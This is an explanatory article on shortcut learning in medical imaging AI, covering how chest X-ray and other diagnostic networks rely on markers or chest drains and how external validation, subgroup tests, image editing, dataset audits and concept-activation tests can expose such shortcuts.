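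Next, they trained generative networks to make COVID-19-negative X-rays resemble those in the positive collection, and vice versa. A second conversion had to restore the original image, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The converted images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often also different markers and borders. The diagnostic networks usually changed their diagnosis when given the converted images, so the conversion had altered features they used. But because the lungs and the markers had both changed, the result doesn't show which of them affected the diagnosis.

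The researchers edited X-rays by hand to test the effect of individual features. They first swapped only the left-right markers between one positive and one negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive patient it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so other features were enough to sustain that diagnosis. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, raised the estimated odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, though the probability stayed below 1%. These edits are direct evidence that the network relied on markers and shoulder position, but the researchers edited too few images to show how much of the networks' overall performance came from markers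 or posture.

The external test had revealed the problem without identifying the markers, and DeGrave and colleagues argue that it may have missed part of the problem. Networks they trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray still had an AUC of at least 0.949 on the other dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a diagnostic network could use sex as a shortcut and score well in both. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their diagnostic networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

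The first part of that argument rests on a measured loss of about half the performance. The second part is less certain, because a shortcut keeps working at a new hospital only if the network recognises the feature there and the feature has the same link to the disease. In the web dataset, front-to-back views were less common in the collection that supplied the COVID-19 cases (26%) than in the NIH images (40%), the reverse of the Spanish pattern. Relying on the view would therefore probably have worsened a network's performance in the external test. Posture is a better example of a shortcut that could survive, since it differed between the positive and negative collections in similar ways in both datasets.

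The Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school, reported that DeGrave thought it safe to assume that doctors rarely or never used these models on patients. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. This would remove the perfect link between hospital and diagnosis, but a weaker link can remain, as it did with the pneumonia networks, where two hospitals supplied both kinds of case in very different proportions.

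### How often performance drops

The COVID-19 networks were an extreme case, but some loss of performance at a new hospital is normal. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies of 86 algorithms. They found that 70 of the algorithms (81%) performed worse on external data than on internal data. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%), and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). None of the study characteristics the reviewers examined was associated with the size of the drop.

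The review covers only published external tests, so overall performance may be worse than it reports. The 16 algorithms that didn't lose performance aren't necessarily reliable either. Yu and colleagues advise caution when external scores are higher, because information can leak between the training and test data, or the external patients can be unrepresentative. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, quotes the example of a public breast ultrasound dataset that contained very straightforward cases.

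Other reviews show how much the result varies with the kind of data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists brain-scan models that kept their performance at a new site, including one whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India. Models based on voice or handwriting often did much worse on new data, and one voice model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. The brain-scan results are encouraging, but a shortcut present at both sites could also produce them.

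An average can obscure this variation. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a review of models for an autoimmune disease, average sensitivity was 0.92 in studies with only internal validation and 0.90 in those with external validation. But the 95% prediction interval for external sensitivity, the range expected to contain a new study's result, ran from 0.32 to 0.99. Only 9 of the 29 studies validated their models externally. Outside imaging, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that AUCs often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in new groups of intensive-care patients.

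### Why a drop doesn't identify its cause

None of these reviews shows how many of the drops in performance came from shortcuts. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that we should expect performance to vary between places, because patients and measurement procedures differ and both change over time. A model with no shortcut can therefore do worse at a second hospital.

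Case mix, the kinds of patients a hospital sees, can produce exactly the same figures as a shortcut. Suppose model B catches 95% of large lung collapses and 35% of small ones. Its sensitivity is 80% at the first hospital, if three quarters of the collapses there are large, and 50% at a hospital where only one quarter are. The calculation is the same as for drains, with size in place of treatment, so readers can't tell from overall sensitivity which of the two is responsible. Size is a property of the disease, so model B needs more training on small collapses, whereas a model that relies on drains needs to stop using them.

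Differences in labels can also make internal and external results hard to compare. *Study Reveals Mixed Results with Deep Learning Model for Breast MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with an AUC of 0.913 in internal validation and 0.767 in external validation. The internal test measured how well the model separated exams that radiologists had rated low-risk from those they had rated high-risk, while the external test measured how well it identified cancer, so comparing the two figures reveals almost nothing about shortcuts. Radiologists had an AUC of 0.913 in the external test, so the patients were not impossibly hard to diagnose, but the test included only 21 cancers.

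The effects of a new scanner are harder to classify. The scanner may produce a blurrier image that hides the disease, which would make any model less accurate. The image may also lack a trace that the model had learned to associate with the disease, in which case a shortcut has failed. Telling these apart requires examining particular features, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

### Do corrections carry over to new hospitals?

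A developer's correction for a shortcut may work only where the developer tested it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined this for shortcuts based on age, sex and race in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), the journal version of their earlier preprint. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

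The main measure was the fairness gap, the difference between two groups of patients in how often a network misses disease. For age, the gap reached 30 percentage points. Networks whose activations contained more information about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps. For age, the correlation between this information and the gap was 0.82 in networks that labelled X-rays as healthy or not.

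Yang and colleagues then tried several corrections during training. Some gave more weight to groups on which the network did badly. Others trained a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when the second succeeded. On new Boston patients, the best of these methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of AUC. In some cases they had drawbacks, such as risk estimates that were less reliable for some groups than for others.

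Networks that were fairer in Boston were not always fairer elsewhere, although those with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere too. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the external data. In another 3, the relationship was positive but weak. In a separate example, a network trained at Stanford wrongly declared sick men and women healthy at almost the same rate there, but on the Boston images the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

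Yang and colleagues found a better way for a developer with data from only one hospital to choose a model than picking the one with the smallest fairness gap there. Choosing the model whose activations revealed the least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps on external data, on average across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and characteristic. This is a good argument for looking inside a model, although activations that reveal a patient's group don't prove that the model relies on that information.

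Some performance gaps between patient groups are also similar at every hospital, so comparing average scores between hospitals won't expose them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a large chest X-ray model on five datasets from several countries. The model consistently missed disease more often in groups such as women and Black patients, and these gaps were larger than those in radiologists' diagnoses. The researchers found this by splitting the results by group at each site.

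### Testing at every hospital, again and again

Some researchers think external validation is the wrong standard. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, point out that developers often choose external datasets that are available rather than ones that represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. A good result on one or two of these datasets then counts as proof that the model works generally. They cite a widely criticised model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer eventually announced that it would tune the model to each hospital.

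They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past patients before using it. The model would then run in silent mode, scoring new patients without showing doctors the scores. The hospital would compare these scores with the eventual diagnoses, adjust the model using the new data, and repeat the tests for as long as it uses the model. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also argue for local evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. Their group includes Oakden-Rayner, who had helped document the chest-drain problem.

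Other researchers still defend external validation. *From bedside to bench* calls it essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it. It agrees that no tool is ever fully validated and that the tests must be repeated, but warns that testing after deployment has its own difficulties. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* treats external validation as an important way to show that a model works in other hospitals and countries. It also criticises journals that insist on external validation for every new model, because this encourages small or unrepresentative tests.

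The disagreement is narrower than the title of Youssef and colleagues' article suggests. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* offers a sensible compromise by matching the test to the intended use. A tool for one hospital mainly needs local testing, while a tool meant for many needs both local testing and testing across hospitals.

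Whether a local test catches a shortcut depends heavily on which X-rays it counts. Model A would pass a test on a hospital's archive if 80% of the collapsed lungs in it had drains. Silent mode could expose the shortcut, but only if the hospital limited the count to X-rays on which doctors would need an alarm, such as the first one taken of each patient. Few of those would show a drain, so model A would miss nearly all the collapsed lungs. If the hospital also counted follow-up X-rays, the test would again include many drains, and model A would score well.

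Adjusting the model to local data can also teach it new shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used different scanners and had different rates of pneumonia. A model tuned there could learn to predict pneumonia from which scanner was used, and this would raise its score on a later test at the same hospital. A test at another hospital would be more likely to expose the shortcut, provided that the scanners there weren't linked to pneumonia rates in the same way.

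## What do stress tests and dataset checks add?

In a stress test, the auditor deliberately breaks the link between a feature and the disease, so there is no need to find a hospital where that link happens to differ. In a dataset check, the auditor looks for the link in the data before anyone has trained a model.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, reviews the research on such methods. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The reviewers chose 37 of 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 for close analysis. They sort the detection methods into those that examine the model, those that examine the data, and those that look for signs of uncertainty and bias. They found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for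 shortcuts nor report on them.

### Performance by subgroup

In the simplest stress test, an auditor splits the existing test set by a feature, such as whether a drain is visible, and calculates the model's performance on each part. This would immediately reveal Model A's failure on untreated patients.

Subgroup results are rare for commercial products. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) found 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 reported both performance and patient numbers by age, sex or race, and the reviewers found no evidence that newer studies did this more often. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that no product approved in Japan came with results by age, sex or ethnicity, and only 15% came with results by scanner maker.

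An overall score leaves room for large differences between groups. Suppose a model's overall sensitivity is *S* and a group makes up a share *x* of the patients with the disease. If every missed case belongs to that group, then:

- lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

Walston and colleagues apply this formula to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%, tested on groups of patients that were 47% women on average. Its sensitivity could be as low as 66% for women, and zero for a group that makes up 14% of the patients. These are worst cases, not estimates, but the published figures don't rule them out.

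Subgroup tests also need many patients. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 139 patients with the disease in each group. If 10% of the people tested have the disease, comparing the sexes requires about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets that Walston and colleagues checked, 14 may be too small for that comparison.

A precisely measured gap can still have a cause other than a shortcut, as may be the case with the subtle hip fractures. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) add that if X-rays with a pacemaker also tend to carry a certain text marker, we can't tell from subgroup scores which of the two the model uses.

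### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training the same network twice on the same images produces two slightly different models, because training starts from random numbers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test. They showed that such models can behave quite differently in stress tests.

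One of their experiments used a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set. The unfamiliar set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), so chance alone would cause some extra variation, but a statistical test suggested that chance didn't explain all of it (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

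Ten copies of a network for skin conditions also varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. This evidence is weaker because the variation was statistically significant for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. Their clearest evidence about shortcuts comes from language models. They measured how closely each copy's judgments about men, women and occupations followed the real share of women in those occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among copies that were about equally good at their main task.

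An audit therefore applies only to the copy that the auditor tested. A developer who retrains the model, even on the same data, needs to test it again. A developer can also train several copies and keep one that relies less on the shortcut, without lowering the ordinary score. That is less likely to work for chest drains, because relying on them improves the ordinary score.

### Hiding the diseased region

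If a model can still detect a disease in images that no longer show the affected organ, it is probably using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers applied this idea to 93,203 chest X-rays from a public collection called PadChest. They prepared five versions of each image:

- the full X-ray
- the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their exact outline
- the X-ray with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
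- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

The researchers used rectangles because blacking out the lungs along their outline leaves their shape visible. They trained separate networks on each version. For pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, all five kinds of network had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 on images masked in the same way as their training images. For pneumonia, networks trained and tested without the rectangular area containing the lungs still had an AUC of 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray had AUCs of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts don't fully explain the results.

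Some of the evidence left in the masked images could have been legitimate, because fluid can lie just outside the outline of the lungs. The researchers therefore showed a sample of these images to a radiology resident. In the images without lungs, the resident found only 2 of 35 abnormalities, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which stays visible when only the lungs are blacked out. This was one reader and a small sample, but the resident did much worse than the networks.

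The same test seemed to show that networks for detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, used the right evidence. Doctors look for glaucoma at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the size of the disc with the size of the hollow in its centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The networks had an AUC of 0.58 with the disc hidden, 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc hidden too, and 0.78 with only the disc visible.

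The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in images of eyes with glaucoma. The AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement tested. The network had apparently learned to treat a larger disc as a sign of disease, and hiding parts of the image couldn't expose this because the shortcut was in the same place as the real evidence. This network was trained on cut-out discs, whose edges make their size obvious, so one trained on whole photographs might rely on size less.

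Auditors can use masking without suspecting a particular feature. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports that a model could classify tumours accurately without any information about the tumour itself. The paper suggests that radiologists introduced the bias when they chose which slices of each scan to include. But masking can also create new shortcuts. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* found that removing the skull from brain scans, a routine preparation step, introduced volume cues and steered a network towards them.

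### Editing the disease out

Masking removes a whole region, while image editing can in principle remove one feature and leave the rest unchanged. Most recent editing tools use a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in many small steps. To edit an X-ray, the software adds noise to it and then removes the noise, guided by a text prompt.

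In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on 487,680 chest X-rays. The user marks one area to change and another to keep. After every step, the software restores the original content of the second area. The rest of the image can adjust slightly, which avoids visible seams.

To recreate the flaw that DeGrave and colleagues had found in COVID-19 models, researchers trained a network on positive images from Spain and negative images from Boston. They then erased the signs of disease from the Spanish images but kept traces of their origin, such as the left-right markers. This produced 2,774 images that a sound model should classify as negative.

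For their second test, they erased the collapsed lung from X-rays and kept the chest drain. The test set contained only 16 real X-rays with a drain and no collapsed lung, and they made another 628 by editing. The table shows the share of images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Real test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, positive and negative images from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
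| COVID-19, positive and negative images from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, trained on the diagnosis alone | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, trained also to outline the collapse and the drain | 93.7% | 81.7% |

All the edited images should be negative, but the first network raised a false alarm on 94.5% of them and the third on 82.1%. The other two networks serve as a check on the editing, because they should have failed as well if the edits had left artifacts that cause any network to fail. The check isn't perfect, since the networks also learned from different data. The last network's drop to 81.7% could come from flaws in the edits, though Pérez-García and colleagues think the network still relies partly on drains.

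### Editing the shortcut in or out

Weng and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the disease and adding or removing the suspected shortcut, which directly tests whether a classifier relies on it. To edit the image, they steer a diffusion model with a second classifier trained to recognise the shortcut. They limit the changes to a small part of the image, which they find by comparing the edited image with the original.

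To check whether the method measures reliance, they trained networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the sick patients had the feature. At 50%, the feature carried no information about the disease. They then flipped the feature in a balanced set of test images and recorded the average change in the predicted probability, ignoring its direction.

| Feature and diagnosis | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
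| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The change grew with the strength of the link, as it should, but it wasn't zero for the networks that had no reason to use the feature. Flipping the pacemaker changed the balanced network's output by 0.12, almost as much as the 0.15 for the network trained at 75%. An auditor who tested only one model and measured 0.12 couldn't tell whether the model relied on pacemakers or reacted to side effects of the editing.

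Averaging the changes with their signs helps, because random side effects tend to cancel out. Removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by an average of 0.40 in the first network and 0.14 in the second, and raised it by 0.01 in the balanced one.

### How an imperfect edit misleads

An image editor learns from the same kind of data as the models it tests, so it can learn the same correlations. Chest drains and collapsed lungs usually appear together, so an editor told to remove a drain might also make the lung look healthy. Model B's score would then drop, and the model would seem to rely on the drain even though it uses only the lung. An editor told to remove the collapsed lung might also remove the drain. Model A would then correctly call the image healthy and pass the test, even though it detects only drains.

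Pérez-García and colleagues showed the second error in an earlier editor, LANCE, which removed the drain along with the collapsed lung. Their own method prevents this by leaving a marked area unchanged, but someone has to outline the drain in each image first. Weng and colleagues reduce the first error by training the classifier that steers the edits only on patients with the disease, so it can't confuse the feature with the diagnosis. Neither group claims to have eliminated unwanted changes.

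An edit can also change too little. In the network whose training data always paired collapsed lungs with drains, adding a drain raised the predicted probability by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The edits may have left enough of the tube for the network to recognise, or other signs in those images may have kept the probability up. An auditor who had only removed drains would have concluded that the network hardly used them. The ink study avoided all these problems by photographing the same moles with and without ink, but a hospital can't insert and remove chest drains just to test a network.

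### Making a model encode more or less of an attribute

Because it is hard to edit a patient's age in an X-ray without changing anything else, Brown and colleagues changed the network instead. Their method, called shortcut testing, adds a second output that predicts age while the network learns to detect disease. Rewarding accurate age predictions during training makes the network encode more information about age, and penalising them makes it encode less. The team trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

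They measured how well a simple predictor could estimate age from each network's activations, and how unfair each network was, meaning how much its rates of missed disease and false alarms varied with age. For pleural effusion, age estimates from the unmodified network were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age. If unfairness rises and falls with the amount of age information, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

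The researchers ran the test on three versions of the training data. In the original, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. The difference was 11.2 years in a biased version, and the researchers removed it in a balanced version.

| Training data | Correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
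| Biased | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | 0.116 | 0.218 |

When there is a shortcut, the correlation is negative because a larger error in estimating age means that the network encodes less about age. The results also show that encoding alone is a poor guide to whether a network relies on a shortcut. Among networks that encoded roughly the same amount about age, with estimation errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by about 47% in those trained on biased data.

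In a network for diagnosing acne, by contrast, changing the amount of age information had no clear effect on fairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075). This was despite acne patients being 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the network encoding age strongly, and its performance differing by up to 53% per decade. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the main cause of the performance differences, and suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the labels may be less reliable. But the correlation is not far from the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so the result does not prove that there was no shortcut.

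Shortcut testing examines a training method rather than a finished model. A hospital can't apply it to a model it has bought, because it would need the training data and the means to train many new copies. The test also detects only shortcuts that affect fairness, so it would miss one that harms patients of all ages equally.

### Checking the data before there is a model

A developer can look for risky features before training anything. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present a method called G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. It builds on *Data AUDIT* (2023) and gives every recorded attribute two scores:

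- utility, or how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis
- detectability, or how well a network can recognise the attribute from the image

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it predicts the disease and leaves a trace in the image. A hospital number that predicts the disease but doesn't affect the image is harmless, and so is a visible mark that is equally common among sick and healthy patients.

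Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the diagnosis *Y*:

- utility = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. After an adjustment for scale and chance, the score is 0 if the attribute gives no information about the diagnosis and 1 if it fully determines the diagnosis. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the chest drain would score about 0.48.

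To measure detectability, Drenkow and colleagues train a network to predict the attribute from images and calculate how much information its predictions give about the true value. Where the disease affects the image, as in an X-ray, they train separate networks for sick and healthy patients. Otherwise a network could guess that a patient has a drain just by recognising a collapsed lung.

They tested the method on a public collection of 25,331 skin images, in which the task was to tell malignant from benign lesions.

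| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The software had resized all the images to the same dimensions, but a network could still infer the original size. A check limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three riskiest attributes.

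The utility scores look tiny, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a shortcut of that strength could harm a network's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, linked to the diagnosis as strongly as the real attribute was, and trained a network on them. They then tested it on images in which the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the link was completely reversed.

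G-AUDIT can't determine whether an attribute is legitimate evidence, so an expert still has to judge each one. It also covers only attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would have detected the chest drain problem automatically, but it would have needed drain labels to do so.

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) developed a check for image-wide properties that nobody has recorded. They split 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two halves and changed the contrast in one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could only learn contrast, because none of the images showed disease. They trained another network in the same way for sharpness, and called the two networks shortcut detectives.

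Both detectives passed two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from one American health system, where positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and period. On the untouched images, the detectives could not separate positive from negative cases, with an AUC near 0.5. After the researchers changed the contrast or sharpness of one group, the detectives separated the two groups almost perfectly.

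Zhang and colleagues then ran the detectives on other COVID-19 collections. On COVIDx, a public collection from the COVID-Net project, the AUC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, so the detectives could separate most positive cases from negative ones even though they had learned nothing about COVID-19. On three collections curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

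A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on images from that collection and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three. A network trained on the American images had an AUC of only 0.78 on its own collection, but 0.75 to 0.79 on the others. This is consistent with contrast and sharpness being shortcuts, although other shortcuts in COVIDx may have contributed to the drop. A collection that passes the check may still contain other shortcuts, because each detective detects only the property it learned.

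The contrast detective also separated real X-rays from ones made by an image generator, with an AUC of 0.05. That is as informative as 0.95, because the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. The generator made whole images instead of editing existing ones, but editing could also shift the contrast. In a test with edited images, a model may therefore change its output because of that shift rather than because the drain was removed.

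### What each method needs

The methods differ in what the auditor must know or have beforehand.

| Method | Must the auditor suspect a feature? | What else it needs | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup test | Yes | Labels for the feature and enough patients in each group | Finished model |
| Masking, as in *Mask of Truth* | No | An outline of the diseased region | Finished model, or new models trained on masked images |
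| Removing the disease, as Pérez-García and colleagues do | Yes | An image editor and outlines of the disease, and of the feature if the two often occur together | Finished model |
| Adding or removing the feature, as Weng and colleagues do | Yes | An image editor and labelled examples of the feature | Finished model |
| Shortcut testing, by Brown and colleagues | Yes | The attribute for every patient and many rounds of training | Way of training |
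| G-AUDIT | No, but someone must have recorded it | A list of attributes for every image | Dataset |
| Shortcut detectives, by Zhang and colleagues | Yes | A way to add the feature to normal images, and a clean dataset for the exams | Dataset |

Masking and G-AUDIT are the best starting points when an auditor doesn't suspect a particular shortcut. Masking can show that a model uses something outside the lungs, but not what that something is. G-AUDIT can identify a suspicious attribute, though it doesn't show whether any model uses it. Once auditors have identified a feature, they can test whether a model relies on it by adding it to images or removing it, if a good enough editing tool exists. Outside researchers can run these editing tests on a commercial product, as they can with the ink test.

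## How does a concept audit work?

A concept audit can test whether a model relies on chest drains when it scores an X-ray for a collapsed lung. The auditor can do this without editing the image. They work out how the network represents a drain in its internal numbers, shift those numbers slightly towards a stronger drain signal, and check whether the score rises.

### Layers, activations and directions

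A neural network processes an image in steps called layers. The first layer does arithmetic on the pixels and passes the resulting list of numbers to the second, which does the same with that list, and so on until the last layer produces the score. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A layer with 512 neurons turns each X-ray into 512 numbers, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space, much as two coordinates define a point on a map.

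To find a concept such as "chest drain" inside a model, auditors usually look for a direction, which combines many neurons. Looking for a single neuron often fails because several neurons can respond to the same concept, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, as Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. If the model's activations for X-rays with drains lie mostly to one side of those for X-rays without them, the direction from the second group towards the first can represent "drain". This assumes that a single direction describes the concept well enough, which is not guaranteed.

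### From example images to a score

The standard procedure comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They called it testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. For a chest drain, it works like this:

1. Collect images with drains and images without them. Kim and colleagues used random images for the second group, and found that 30 images of a concept were sometimes enough.
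2. Run all the images through the trained network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two groups apart from these activations. The probe places a flat boundary between the groups. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the arrow at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the images with drains.
4. Test the probe on images it was not trained on.
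5. Take X-rays of collapsed lungs and calculate, for each one, whether a small step along the CAV raises the network's score for a collapsed lung.
6. Repeat the procedure with other random images, to find out what scores arise by chance.

Step 4 matters because a layer often has more neurons than the auditor has images. A linear probe can then separate almost any two groups of images perfectly, even groups chosen at random, so its accuracy on its training images is not evidence that the layer encodes the concept.

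*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the questions that steps 4 and 5 address. The probe's accuracy on new images measures whether the layer encodes the concept, while the effect on the score is meant to measure whether the model relies on it.

### A calculation by hand

Step 5 uses the gradient, a list of how quickly the disease score rises as each activation increases. Multiplying the gradient by the CAV, neuron by neuron, and adding up the results gives the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the score changes along the concept direction. Writing *g*(*x*) for the gradient of image *x* and *v* for the CAV, scaled to length 1:

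- *S*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) · *v*
- TCAV score = (number of images in the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, the CAV for "drain" is (0.6, 0.8), and the auditor has five X-rays of collapsed lungs.

| X-ray | Gradient | Calculation | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 | −0.5 |
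| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |

Three of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6.

With these five gradients, every direction scores either 0.4 or 0.6, except for a few that make a derivative exactly zero. Half of all directions score 0.6, so a random direction has an even chance of matching the CAV's score. The CAV's 0.6 is therefore not evidence that the model relies even mildly on drains. Extreme scores can be just as uninformative, since almost any random direction would score 0 or 1 if all five gradients were nearly identical.

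The TCAV score also counts only the sign of each derivative. A derivative of 0.001 adds as much as a derivative of 10, so a score of 1 means that the effect is consistent, not that it is large.

### Comparing with chance

The CAV depends on which random images the auditor draws. Suppose another draw gives (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The derivatives become 0.8, −0.2, −0.2, 1.0 and −0.5, and the score falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The audit would then suggest that drains lower the disease score, when the first draw suggested that they raise it.

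Kim and colleagues therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, with different random images each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. This test removed some misleading results, such as a high score for "dotted" in a network's recognition of zebras. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs fitted to random images in place of concept images, instead of with 0.5. Passing such a test doesn't make an effect important. For example, if the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 is enough to pass the test against 0.5.

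Using more random images doesn't necessarily make the TCAV score more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that using ten times as many random images cut the variance of the CAV to about a tenth, but in most of their experiments the TCAV score varied about as much as before. They attribute this mainly to images whose derivative is close to zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. They recommend splitting the random images over many runs and averaging the scores.

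Schnoor and colleagues disagree with splitting the images. They fit one CAV to all of them and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one, in which a clearly positive derivative counts as nearly 1 and a derivative near zero counts as about a half. Under their statistical assumptions, one version of this score has the same average as the repeated runs and varies no more than they do. They tested it on photographs of birds, so it still needs a trial on medical images. Either approach is better than reporting a single run.

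### Captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues first tested TCAV on a task where they could check its results. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed on it. In one training set the caption always matched the picture, and in others it was often wrong. They then measured how much each network relied on the captions by testing it on images without them. All the networks relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs, but some relied on the caption to recognize cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

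They also showed heat maps from two of these networks to 50 people, who correctly identified the more important of the two features 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A printed caption is a fair stand-in for the letters on an X-ray, but it is easier to separate from the object in the picture than a drain is from the lung around it.

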